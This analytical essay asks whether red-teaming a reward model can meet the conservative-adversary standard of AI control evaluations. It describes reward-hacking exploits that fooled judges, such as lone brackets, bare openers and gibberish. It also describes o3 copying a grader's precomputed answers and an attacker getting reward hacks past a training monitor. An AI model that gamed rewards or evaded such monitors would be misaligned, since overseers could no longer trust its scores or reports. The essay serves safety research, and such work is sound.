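# Whether red-teaming a reward model can meet the conservative-adversary standard of AI control evaluations

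## Reward models, red teams and the meaning of a failed search

A reward model scores answers, and developers use those scores as the reward when they train another model. They use reward models because having people judge every answer would be too slow and expensive. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the Chinese company Xiaomi's technical report on its language model of that name, reports that each step of training produced about 25,000 attempts at tasks, every one of which needed a score.

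A reward model's score is an imperfect stand-in for quality. If the reward model gives high scores to some kind of bad answer, training can push the model being trained to produce such answers repeatedly. Some developers therefore have people or other models look for these errors before training starts. When a thorough search finds none, whether developers can conclude that training will be safe depends on who searched and how their search compares with the one that training itself carries out.

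### Training against a score

The best-known way to build a reward model belongs to reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators see a prompt with two answers and mark the one they prefer. The reward model, usually a language model with an extra output that yields a single number, then learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, write the standard loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, as follows:

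$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_\ell)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(R_\theta(x,y_w) - R_\theta(x,y_\ell)\big)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer, $y_\ell$ the rejected one, and $D$ the collection of such triples. $R_\theta(x,y)$ is the score that the reward model, with parameters $\theta$, gives to answer $y$. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the data, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The formula comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons in which the chance that one item beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. If the two scores are equal, that chance is one half and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer scores two points higher, its predicted chance of winning rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores two points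 lower, the loss is 2.13.

This loss does not determine the scores of answers unlike those in the data, so the reward model extrapolates, sometimes badly. Bukharin and colleagues found that several highly rated reward models gave high scores to answers without punctuation and to answers with random text in the middle.

In the second stage developers train the policy, the language model that is to earn the high scores. A reinforcement learning algorithm samples answers from it and makes the better-scored ones more likely. The usual objective has two terms:

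$$\max_{\phi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P,\; y\sim \pi_\phi(\cdot|x)}\Big[R_\theta(x,y)\Big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\phi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot|x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the average score of the policy $\pi_\phi$, with parameters $\phi$, on prompts drawn from a distribution $P$. The second is a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for differing from the starting policy $\pi_0$. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_\phi(y|x)/\pi_0(y|x))$ over answers sampled from the trained policy. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different.

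The KL penalty discourages unusual answers but does not rule them out. Suppose the starting policy produces a certain kind of answer once in a thousand tries, and training turns it into a policy that produces nothing else. If the relative frequencies within that kind stay the same, the KL divergence is $\log 1000$, or about 6.9. The change then improves the training objective if it raises the average score by more than $6.9\beta$. Some developers leave the penalty out. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) set $\beta$ to zero in most of their runs, and found that when they used the penalty, it worked much like stopping training early.

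In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now the standard way to train models on mathematics and code, the reward comes from a verifier that checks each answer against something known, rather than from a model of human preferences. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, distinguishes programs that compare the final answer with a reference, programs that run the answer (for instance against software tests), and language models that act as judges. A judge typically receives the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer and replies yes or no, which becomes a reward of 1 or 0. Xiaomi used one of its own models this way to grade the open-ended parts of office tasks. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats all of these as one kind of object, an evaluator that stands in for an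 objective nobody can measure directly. The term "reward model" therefore covers language models used as judges or verifiers, since a policy can learn to get high scores from them in the same way. Rule-based programs also make errors, though developers often trust them enough to check a reward model against them.

### Exploits, reward hacking and the gold standard

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a case that shows most of what can go wrong. Rule-based verifiers for mathematics problems often reject correct answers written in an unfamiliar form, so the team fine-tuned a small language model to give every rejected answer a second check. Fine-tuning improved the model's results on a fixed test set. Among answers the rules had rejected, the fine-tuned model recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49% before fine-tuning, and 73% of the answers it accepted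 were correct, up from 68%.

Then they trained a seven-billion-parameter policy against this combination, with no KL penalty. For about 450 iterations nothing looked wrong. After that the reward shot up, while the true quality of the answers fell steeply towards the end of the run. The policy was answering with a single character, such as an opening curly bracket, or with long stretches of gibberish, and the verifier marked both as correct. The original verifier had done worse on the test set, but it caused no such collapse in the same set-up. The best policy trained with it also scored higher on mathematics benchmarks (57.3 on average, against 55.6).

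The lone bracket is an exploit, meaning an answer, or a kind of answer, that the reward model scores highly although it is bad by the intended standard. Reward hacking happens when the policy learns to produce exploits instead of good answers. A reward model can have exploits that the policy never learns to produce. When Huang and colleagues later tested a range of trick answers on the original verifier, it accepted nearly empty ones about 24% of the time, yet the policy trained against it had never shifted toward such answers. They suspect that their policy was too weak to exploit the flaw. If they are right, a stronger policy might do so, and the clean training run is as much evidence about that policy as about the verifier.

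Only some errors in a reward model can be exploited. Gupta and Joshi separate random errors, which are unrelated to what the answer looks like, from systematic ones, which depend on some property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword. A policy can't learn to trigger random errors, but it can learn to trigger systematic ones if it produces the relevant property often enough for training to reinforce it. The survey's main finding is that this difference matters more than the error rate. Random errors mostly slow learning, whereas wrong acceptances that the policy can trigger sometimes ruin a run, even when they are rare at the start.

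Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found their exploit by accident. One of their training runs collapsed, and they saw that the policy was writing answers of fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", with nothing after them. The judge, a general-purpose model with 72 billion parameters, kept marking these as correct. The researchers then tested other judges systematically and found that many would accept a bare opener or even a lone colon. They already knew what kind of flaw to look for when they began this deliberate search.

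An answer can be called an exploit only if someone knows it is bad. Researchers therefore compare the reward model's score with a judgement of the answer's true quality, called the gold standard. This judgement may come from people, a rule-based checker, or a stronger model standing in for people. Huang and colleagues used OpenAI's model GPT-4o. At each checkpoint, they sampled 1,000 training questions, had the policy answer them, and compared GPT-4o's verdicts with the reward. They had also checked GPT-4o against two human annotators on 1,000 answers and found close agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). However, Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4o accepted the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer to 29% of the questions in one of their test sets.

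The phrase "gold standard" comes largely from Gao and colleagues, who needed far more human judgements than they could afford. They used a fixed reward model with six billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled the comparisons used to train smaller reward models, and it also graded the policies trained against those smaller models. As a policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the set-up with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and asked how much improvement a given amount of preference data can support. The gain in gold score grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed between the policy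 and its starting point. Because of the logarithm, ten times as much data supports only a slightly larger move away from the starting policy. Collecting more preferences therefore reduces the problem slowly, which is one reason to search for the reward model's errors directly.

### Red teams, safety cases and control evaluations

A red team is a group of people or models that deliberately searches for failures. When the target is a reward model, the team searches for exploits, and a bounded search of this kind, done before training or between training runs, is an audit. The team may write trick answers by hand, have a language model propose them, or train a second policy solely to find them.

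A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an AI system is unlikely to cause unacceptable harm in a given setting. The writer first specifies the outcomes to rule out, then argues step by step that deploying the system will not lead to them. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) sketches such arguments to address the risk that an AI system could covertly pursue goals its developers did not intend.

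One of their arguments rests on control evaluations, which test whether the safeguards around an AI system would hold even if the system tried to defeat them. A red team plays the system's part, a blue team defends the safeguards and repairs them when they fail, and a judge decides whether the red team's proposals are fair and serious. This continues until the red team has no more proposals that the judge accepts.

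The evidence from such a process is that capable people tried to get past the safeguards and failed. Balesni and colleagues require the red team to be better at subverting the safeguards than the AI system it stands in for, since otherwise its failure would not be strong evidence about what the system could do. The conservative-adversary standard is the requirement that the stand-in be no weaker than the real threat.

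### From a failed search to a safe training run

Some searches for flaws in rewards have also ended when the attacker could no longer succeed. Bukharin and colleagues trained an adversarial policy to find answers that a reward model overrated, added those answers to the reward model's training data as rejected examples, and repeated the process. They stopped after two rounds, when their attack no longer succeeded. Xiaomi did something similar with the coding environments in which it trained MiMo-V2.6, but it searched for ways to pass the tests without doing the work, such as recovering a leaked solution, rather than for errors in a judge's verdicts. A "hack agent" looked for exploits and engineers closed the ones it found, repeating this until the agent could not find a successful exploit in any of the environments.

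Neither group of researchers draws the conclusion a developer would want from a failed search, that the reward model has no exploits that matter and is therefore safe to train a policy against. Bukharin and colleagues report that policies could train on their hardened reward models for three times as many steps as on ordinary ones without reward hacking. That is a large gain, but a much weaker claim than the absence of exploits. They also say that the only reliable way they knew to measure a reward model's robustness was to train against it and see how long reward hacking took to appear. *MiMo-V2.6* warns that the policy may discover shortcuts that the screening missed, and Xiaomi kept auditing during training. The logged share of attempts with confirmed hacking stayed below 2% throughout. That is low, but 2% of a batch of 25,000 would still be 500 attempts in a single step, and the figure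 excludes any hacking that nobody confirmed.

The developer's reasoning depends on a premise that usually goes unstated, which is that the red team would have found every exploit the policy would find. We can call this coverage. In control evaluations there is some reason to hope for it because, as Balesni and colleagues point out, a red team can try again after a failed attack, whereas an AI system in use will mostly get caught the first time. In training, the policy has this advantage instead. A bad answer that fails to fool the reward model only earns a low score, and thousands more attempts follow in the next step. But the red team can also test ideas that the policy would hardly ever stumble on. Huang and colleagues did this when they found verifier flaws that their own training run had not exploited.

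Published error rates are not enough to determine which search finds more errors. According to Gupta and Joshi, almost all of these rates come from fixed sets of answers, while a reward model used in training scores answers that change as the policy learns. They suspect that audits on fixed sets understate how often a policy will produce exploitable errors, but say that nobody has measured this directly during training.

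To judge the premise, we need to know what the conservative-adversary standard requires and how the search during training differs from a red team's search in method and budget. The gold standard also matters, because a red team can find an exploit and mistake it for a good answer. We can also check the premise against past cases in which a reward model was audited and developers then trained policies against it. Where the premise fails, a developer can still strengthen the red team or limit how far the policy searches.

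## What the conservative-adversary standard requires

The conservative-adversary standard requires a red team to be at least as good at defeating the safeguards in question as the AI system it stands in for. The team may write worse code than the system and still meet the standard. Balesni and colleagues ask for slightly more, a red team that is better than the system at defeating the safeguards. A red team can stop meeting the standard if the developer replaces the AI system with a stronger one. The team's earlier failure to defeat the same safeguards then becomes weaker evidence that they work.

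Balesni and colleagues give four reasons why a red team may currently have an advantage over the AI system under test. The red team can make repeated attempts, which a deployed system mostly cannot. The red team can also use knowledge and tools that the system lacks, such as the company's security procedures and a search engine. Finally, it can get help from less capable but trusted AI systems, which narrows the gap if the system under test is better than any human at the task.

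These four reasons are advantages of the red team's position, and none of them rests on a measured comparison of the red team and the AI system. Some of them depend on the deployment. Balesni and colleagues note that under some arrangements failed attempts could go unnoticed for a long time, which would give the system repeated attempts too. They know of no reliable way to show that a red team is more capable than the system, and they say it is unclear whether any red team could be once AI systems are capable enough. When they wrote in 2024, by their account, the best public AI agents could carry out tasks that take a person up to 30 minutes. *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), from the American AI company Anthropic, describes its model Claude Mythos Preview as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a specialist hours or days. The four reasons need to be checked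 again for each new system, and whether they apply to reward models depends on how a policy searches during training.

Developers can at least compare one red team with another. In an October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic reported comparing an automated red team with people offered rewards for finding flaws. Both worked on the same eight questions and the same three generations of a safeguard. The automated red team matched or beat the best human result in all 24 combinations, and it took one or two days, while the human programme took weeks to months. This is good evidence that the automated red team is stronger than those people, but it doesn't show that it is stronger than an AI system trying to defeat the same safeguards, which is the comparison a control evaluation needs.

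### Realistic tests, full effort and incentives

A sufficiently skilled red team can still produce weak evidence, so Balesni and colleagues add further assumptions. The developer must have identified every unacceptable outcome, because no one will test for an outcome they haven't thought of. The tests must resemble the situations where harm could occur. The safeguards must also stay effective after the tests, even if human reviewers grow less vigilant or the setting changes.

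Testers must also bring out the full ability of any AI system that takes part, because the red team may attack with the model itself. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes control evaluations in which the red team fine-tunes or prompts the model to attempt a harmless substitute for real harm. If the model underperforms, either deliberately or because the testers prompted it badly, the attack will be weaker than the model could make it. According to Balesni and colleagues, testers often find more ability when they spend more resources looking for it, and the methods improve quickly, so it is hard to write rules that guarantee sufficient effort. An audit that uses a language model to propose trick answers has the same problem.

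The red team may also lack the motivation to succeed. Finding a serious flaw can delay a release, so people who would profit from the release have a reason to search less hard. Balesni and colleagues suggest paying more for bigger flaws, giving the team no stock options in the developer, and bringing in outsiders. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, also worry that people may get bored and stop looking for new attacks after a long run of failures. The hypothetical developer in their safety case pays contractors a bonus for success and drops those who do much worse than the rest.

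Outside checks seem to be rare in published research. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot review of ten alignment papers, none of which cited an outside replication, audit or red-team exercise that had tested its main claim. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs up to 28%, but outside checks would still be uncommon at that rate.

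The people who repair the safeguards can also weaken the evidence by fitting their repairs to the attacks they have seen. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the developer does not train the safeguards on the red team's attempts, except through the routine patching that would also run after release. Bukharin and colleagues deliberately trained on the attacks they found. When their attack later failed, that was good evidence of resistance to that attack, but weaker evidence of resistance to other attackers than if a new red team had failed.

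### The standard in recent safety cases

Clymer and colleagues state the standard almost directly when they claim that red team members are, on average, more competent than the people they stand in for, and have competitive resources and good incentives. This claim is fairly easy to support because the threat they consider is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. A developer can hire people with a record of defeating safeguards and give them at least as much money, information and access as such a novice.

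Their argument can also hold even if the red team sometimes succeeds. For each member of the red team, their evaluation plots the number of harmful requests that succeeded against the time spent attacking. The developer then estimates whether that much effort would deter real attackers. Testing continues after release, when many more people start looking for flaws.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* points out that a malicious outsider may put much more effort into causing harm with a model than a developer's own staff would. It therefore calls it naive to assume that outsiders can't cause harm if staff can't. To compensate, it proposes giving the red team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, or safeguards set to be easier to defeat than the real ones. It also recommends keeping the red team separate from the people who built the safeguards, so that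 the two groups are less likely to share blind spots. These measures are sensible, but a developer can't know how large an advantage to give without some estimate of how much more effort an outsider would put in.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) includes a checklist of possible defeaters, or reasons a safety argument might fail. One item concerns threat actors whose capabilities are unknown or still developing, for example because they have undisclosed tools. This doubt is minor if the adversary is a novice with a small budget, but it may be the main one if the adversary is an AI system more capable than any before it.

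### What a failed search does to the probabilities

Bayes' rule shows how much the red team's strength matters. Let $p$ be the probability, before the search, that the reward model has at least one exploit that matters, and let $d$ be the probability that the red team finds an exploit if there is one. Assume the team never reports an exploit that isn't real.

The search can then fail in two ways. Either an exploit exists and the team misses it, which has probability $p(1-d)$, or no exploit exists, which has probability $1-p$. The chance that an exploit remains after a failed search is the first probability divided by the sum of both:

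$$P(\text{exploit exists} \mid \text{search failed}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + 1 - p}$$

Suppose $p$ is 0.5. If the red team would find an existing exploit 90% of the time ($d$ = 0.9), finding none lowers the chance that one exists from 50% to about 9% (0.05 divided by 0.55). If $d$ is 0.3, the chance falls only to about 41% (0.35 divided by 0.85), though the report of the search could be the same.

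A starting probability of 0.5 may be too low for a reward model that nobody has audited, given how many judges accepted the bare openers that Zhao and colleagues tried. If $p$ is 0.95, there is still a 66% chance that an exploit exists even after the strong red team fails to find one.

Search planners use the same reasoning for lost objects. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (2014) describes how analysts took account of four unsuccessful stages in the search for an airliner lost in the Atlantic. For each of 75,000 possible locations on the ocean floor, they calculated the probability that a search would have detected the wreck if it had been there. They then shifted probability from well-searched places to poorly searched ones. A red team's chance of finding an exploit likewise depends on the kind of exploit. If the team searched thoroughly for answers with odd formatting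 and hardly at all for confident false arguments, its failure to find any exploits is weak evidence that there are none of the second kind.

For a reward model, $d$ is usually unknown. Suppose a developer thinks its red team is equally likely to be the strong one ($d = 0.9$) or the weak one ($d = 0.3$), and $p$ is again 0.5. After a failed search, the chance of an exploit is about 29%. This is higher than 25%, the simple average of the strong team's 9% and the weak team's 41%, because weak teams fail more often, so a failure raises the probability that the team was the weak one from 50% to 61%.

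Before training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic searched its training environments, the tasks in which the model would earn rewards, for opportunities to hack the reward. Anthropic reports that the search found numerous problems, which its staff fixed, but that nobody had quantified how effective the search was. The company later discovered that it had trained the model on faulty environments, so the search had missed some problems.

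Navaie argues that researchers should treat safety claims as conjectures that must survive severe tests. A severe test is one that a false claim would probably fail, which for a search means that $d$ is close to 1. Reporting the number of hours or attempts in an audit does not show that $d$ is high. Planting known exploits and counting how many the red team finds would be a better check, though this measures $d$ only for exploits like the planted ones.

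### Coverage and three possible conclusions

A developer about to train a policy can tolerate some exploits, as long as the policy never finds them. Let $R$ be the set of exploits that the red team would find with the time and tools it has, and $T$ the set that the policy would find during training. Coverage is the condition

$$T \subseteq R,$$

which means that $R$ contains everything in $T$. If the red team searched and found nothing, $R$ is empty. If coverage holds, $T$ must then be empty too. Other exploits may remain in the reward model, but they don't matter for this training run, because the policy would not find them either.

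Coverage is therefore a stronger condition than a high value of $d$, because it rules out reward hacking in the planned run, while a high $d$ only makes a remaining exploit less likely. A red team can also be better than the policy at finding exploits overall and still lack coverage. Suppose a reward model has 100 exploits, of which the red team would find 90 and the policy only three. If one of the policy's three is among the ten that the red team would miss, training can still go wrong after the developer repairs the other 90. A much weaker red team would have been enough if it had found those three.

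Coverage is harder to establish because training is partly random and because repairs can change which exploits a policy learns. Two runs with the same policy may find different exploits, so $T$ has to include every exploit that the policy has a real chance of finding. A policy that can no longer gain reward from one exploit may learn another, so the failed search has to be of the repaired reward model that the developer will use.

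Clymer and colleagues come close to asking for coverage when they set up their red team so that it can do anything the novices can do. But a red team might never think of an attack that it could carry out. Partly for this reason, they recommend a diverse red team, so that its members together try a wide enough range of strategies.

With this condition in place, we can separate three claims that a developer might make after a failed search:

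- **This red team found no exploit.** This is a record of what happened. It is reliable if the team searched as described and if the gold standard would have shown which highly scored answers were bad.
- **The policy will find no exploit.** This is the claim a developer needs before training. It requires coverage, or at least a high probability of it, and it applies only to a particular policy and training run.
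- **No exploit exists.** This would make training safe for any policy, but hardly any search could establish it.

Huang and colleagues' original verifier had exploits that their policy never used, so a developer could have correctly predicted a clean run while wrongly declaring the verifier free of exploits.

Several authors doubt that testing can show that a system has no flaws. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) compares red-teaming to software testing, where a program can take far more paths than anyone can test. Estimating the program's reliability from a sample of those paths requires assumptions about how errors are distributed, and the tests can't provide those assumptions. Navaie argues that no finite set of tests can give complete assurance about a general-purpose AI system, because its possible inputs and outputs are effectively unlimited. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus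 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls red-teaming a pillar of AI risk assessment but acknowledges that red teams sometimes miss vulnerabilities.

These arguments weaken the claim that no exploit exists. They weaken the claim about the policy less, because the policy also goes through a finite number of answers. But they make $d$ harder to estimate, since a developer who doesn't know what kinds of exploit a reward model has can't easily say what share of them a red team would find.

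### Attackers that adapt

Researchers in adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learned models, have a long history of testing defences against stand-ins for real attackers that were too weak. Early work concerned adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has altered to make a model misclassify them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) recounts how researchers regularly broke defences published at leading conferences, often with variants of simple, known attacks. The field concluded that a convincing test needs an adaptive attacker, one who knows how the defence works, changes method to suit it and has plenty of computing power. Nasr and colleagues found that 12 recently published defences for language models failed against such attackers, although the original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of them.

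A reward model resembles those defences because the developer usually fixes it before training starts, and the policy then adapts to whatever it rewards. In their survey of verifiers, Gupta and Joshi found error rates from fixed sets of answers almost everywhere. Measuring error rates this way is similar to testing against old attacks, which gave researchers too much confidence in their defences.

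The two standards differ. Nasr and colleagues want to know whether a defence can be broken at all, so they give the attacker a large amount of computing power. A safety case needs a red team at least as strong as one particular threat, which may be much weaker than that attacker. Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations can be too conservative, raising false alarms and burdening developers unnecessarily. A red team that finds exploits no policy would reach may lead a developer to spend time on repairs that make no difference to training.

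How strong the stand-in should be therefore depends on what the real threat can do. Anthropic had to make this judgement when it tested a monitor that watches for reward hacking during training. The monitor detected about 90% of a set of realistic reward hacks often enough for staff to rate them as severe issues. Anthropic then had a deliberate attacker try to get reliably detected hacks past the monitor. The attacker brought none of them below the level for a severe issue with one attempt per hack, but about 40% with repeated attempts and feedback. Anthropic considers the attacker with repeated attempts unrealistically strong, because it does not train its models against this monitor. That reason doesn't apply to a reward model, because the policy trains directly on the reward model's scores and gets feedback on every attempt.

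## How a policy in training searches for the reward model's errors

A policy gets feedback on every answer it writes during training, but the feedback is usually a single number, with no explanation of what was right or wrong. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, whatever the reason for the high score, so it finds the reward model's errors even though the policy is never instructed to look for them.

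### One training step

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, trains an extra network to predict how well an answer will score, and reinforces answers that beat the prediction. GRPO saves the cost of that network by comparing several answers to the same question. One step goes as follows:

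1. The current policy writes a group of answers to a question (64 of them in *DeepSeekMath*).
2. The reward model gives each answer a score $r_i$.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage, $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean})/\text{std}$.
4. The algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. The further an advantage is from zero, the stronger the adjustment.

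A cap on how far one batch can shift each token's probability keeps the policy from changing too fast. When the reward model scores only whole answers, every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If a single phrase led the reward model to overrate a long answer, the update reinforces the whole answer, and training favors the phrase over the rest only after it has appeared in many different high-scoring answers.

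*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) considers a judge that scores each answer 1 if it accepts it and 0 if it rejects it. In a group of eight answers, each accepted answer has an advantage of $\sqrt{7(1-q)/(8q)}$, where $q$ is the share of the group that the judge accepts. If a question is too hard for the policy, the judge might reject seven honest but wrong attempts and accept an eighth answer that is just a single bracket. The mean score is then 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.354, so the bracket's advantage is 0.875 divided by 0.354, or about 2.5. On an easier question, the judge might accept four correct answers as well as the bracket, whose advantage would then be only about 0.7, the same as that of each correct answer.

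| Answers accepted, out of 8 | Advantage of an accepted answer | Advantage of a rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none accepted | 0 |
| 1 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| 5 | 0.72 | −1.21 |
| 8 | 0 | none rejected |

An exploit therefore helps the policy most when honest work fails. In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, exploits became established only on hard questions, where an accepted exploit had about 2.6 times the advantage it had on easy ones. The direction of this difference matches what the arithmetic predicts, but difficulty may not explain all of it because the hard and easy questions came partly from different sources.

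The advantages in the table are zero when the judge gives all eight answers the same score. If it rejects all eight, the group has no effect on the policy, so a failed exploit isn't penalized. If the policy has collapsed to writing only brackets and the judge accepts them all, the advantages are again zero, and only a KL penalty, if there is one, would push the policy back towards honest answers.

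### Whose gradient it is

Training a policy involves computing gradients, and it is tempting to conclude that the policy has "gradient access" to the reward model. In ordinary language-model training it does not. The gradient of a quantity lists how much the quantity would change if each parameter changed slightly. For the policy's average reward on a prompt $x$, it is

$$\nabla_\phi\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\phi}\big[R(x,y)\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\phi}\Big[\big(R(x,y)-b\big)\,\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(y|x)\Big],$$

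where $b$ is a baseline, a reference score such as the group mean in GRPO.

The average reward is the sum, over all possible answers, of $\pi_\phi(y|x)\,R(x,y)$. Changing the policy's parameters $\phi$ changes the probability of each answer but not the reward model's score for it, so only $\pi_\phi$ needs differentiating. Since $\nabla_\phi \pi_\phi = \pi_\phi \nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi$, the gradient of the sum is an average over the policy's own answers. Subtracting $b$ from the reward does not change this average, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and the gradient of a constant is zero.

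The formula uses the gradient of the policy but not of the reward model. $R(x,y)$ is only a number that sets how strongly to reinforce an answer, so a person typing in scores could replace the reward model without changing the algorithm. *DeepSeekMath* writes several training methods in this form, with the reward affecting only the coefficient in front of $\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi$.

A red team that holds the reward model's weights can compute how the score would respond to small changes in the answer. The policy's training never uses this information. It is only a partial guide for text, because words are discrete and can't be moved slightly in the direction that raises the score. *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* (2026) deals with this by adjusting a continuous representation of the answer and converting it back into words at the end.

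Image generators are the main exception. An image is a grid of continuous values, and many generators produce one by removing random noise in differentiable steps. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) passed the gradient of a reward model's score back through the image to the generator's parameters. With a reward model that rates the beauty of images, their method raised the score more than 200 times faster than a reinforcement learning method that used only scores. The images improved at first, but eventually the generator produced nearly the same high-scoring image every time, which the researchers describe as reward hacking.

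Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, compare this kind of reward hacking to adversarial examples, because a tiny change to an image can greatly raise its score. They measured how steeply a reward model's score could fall when an image changed slightly. As this steepness rose during training, two other reward models tended to rate the images lower (correlations of −0.80 and −0.67). This pattern is consistent with the generator exploiting the reward model's quirks, although the other two models only approximate human taste.

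*Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) does something similar with text, using a reward model's gradients to steer a language model that fills in masked words rather than writing from left to right. A red team testing a reward model for systems like these can't count on having more information about its gradients than the training process uses, as it can in the usual case, where training uses only scores.

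### The red team's four advantages

Balesni and colleagues had deployed AI systems in mind when they gave their four reasons for expecting a strong red team. Some of those reasons apply better than others to a policy in training.

The policy benefits from repeated attempts because a failed exploit barely reduces the chance that it tries something similar. The failed exploit has an advantage of −0.35 if one other answer in its group succeeded and zero if none did. Balesni and colleagues suggest preventing separate copies of an AI system from sharing what they learn about the safeguards. In training, however, every answer in a batch updates the same parameters, so one lucky answer affects how the policy responds to later questions.

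The red team learns more from each attempt than the policy does. After a failure, it can read the judge's explanation, guess what the judge is checking and design the next answer to test that guess, whereas a failed attempt only slightly changes the policy's probabilities. This makes the red team's search more efficient, but it would have to be far more efficient to make up for the number of attempts the policy makes in a full training run.

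The red team has more information than the policy. Besides the weights, it can have the judge's instructions, the reference answers, the reward model's training data and published lists of exploits that worked on similar models. The policy normally has no access to these, although its pretraining data may have included some of the published research.

This advantage is smaller than it sounds, because an attacker can find severe flaws from scores alone. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a language model to attack a reward model that ranked first on a leading benchmark. Without access to the reward model's weights or gradients, the attacker found gibberish that scored 43.8 on average, compared with 17.5 for reference answers by OpenAI's GPT-5. Random strings of tokens averaged −3.4, so the attacker must have found particular patterns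 that the reward model overrated.

A policy's access to tools depends on the training set-up. A policy that answers mathematics questions in plain text may have none, while a red team can write scripts and search the literature. A policy training as an agent often has a command line and a file system, and may be able to inspect parts of the grading process. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 language models multi-step tasks with tools and counted how often they took illegitimate shortcuts. In one case, OpenAI's o3 found the grader's file of precomputed answers and copied them, using two tool calls instead of about eight. Simple precautions, including restricting what the models could access, cut the rate of exploits by 88%. This suggests that a developer has a good deal of control over the advantage a policy gets from tools, although the study tested already trained models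 against grading programs, not policies training against a reward model.

A red team searching for a reward model's errors can use weaker, trusted AI systems, which the policy usually can't. These systems help mostly by adding capability. But when a developer is training its strongest model yet, the policy may become more capable than any model available to the red team. Even a copy of the starting policy would give the red team only the abilities the policy had before training.

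The policy's advantage in capability over the red team is likely to matter most for exploits that look like good work, which people also find hard to recognise. For example, a weaker red team could fail to write a false proof that convinces a strong judge, however long it tried. A more capable policy has little advantage when the exploit is a lone bracket, which takes no skill to write.

### Answers the policy never writes

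Unlike a red team, a policy trained with GRPO can't learn an exploit it never samples, because GRPO reinforces only answers that the policy has written. Lyu and colleagues trained a small policy against a judge with known flaws, without first teaching the policy any of the tricks that fooled the judge. Only 5 of 76,800 answers used a trick from the 14 families they were tracking, and no exploit took hold. The same flaws ruined other runs that started from policies more inclined to use the tricks.

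A red team can type in an answer that the policy would write once in a billion tries. The attack by Zhang and colleagues relied on a similar freedom. Their attacker wrote ordinary language, and a fixed scrambling of the vocabulary turned it into gibberish before the reward model scored it. The researchers found a real flaw in the reward model, but because an ordinary policy has no such scrambler, their result gives little evidence about whether normal training would find it.

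If reinforcement learning could only change how often a policy does things it already does, a red team could in principle find the policy's likely exploits by sampling heavily from the starting policy. Researchers disagree about how far reinforcement learning is limited in this way. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) studied a model that answers questions by searching for information. Reinforcement learning mostly made the model favor existing strategies that led to correct answers, without noticeably adding new ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes a body of research with similar findings, but also controlled experiments in which training greatly raised the number of problems a model could solve in several attempts. The researchers who ran those experiments take this as a sign of new ways of reasoning.

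*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these results. Rewards alone mostly redistribute probability among answers the model can already reach, but they can lead to new behavior when training also includes search, interaction with an environment or new information. On this view, a policy that writes short answers to a judge is easier to anticipate than an agent that can run code and see the results.

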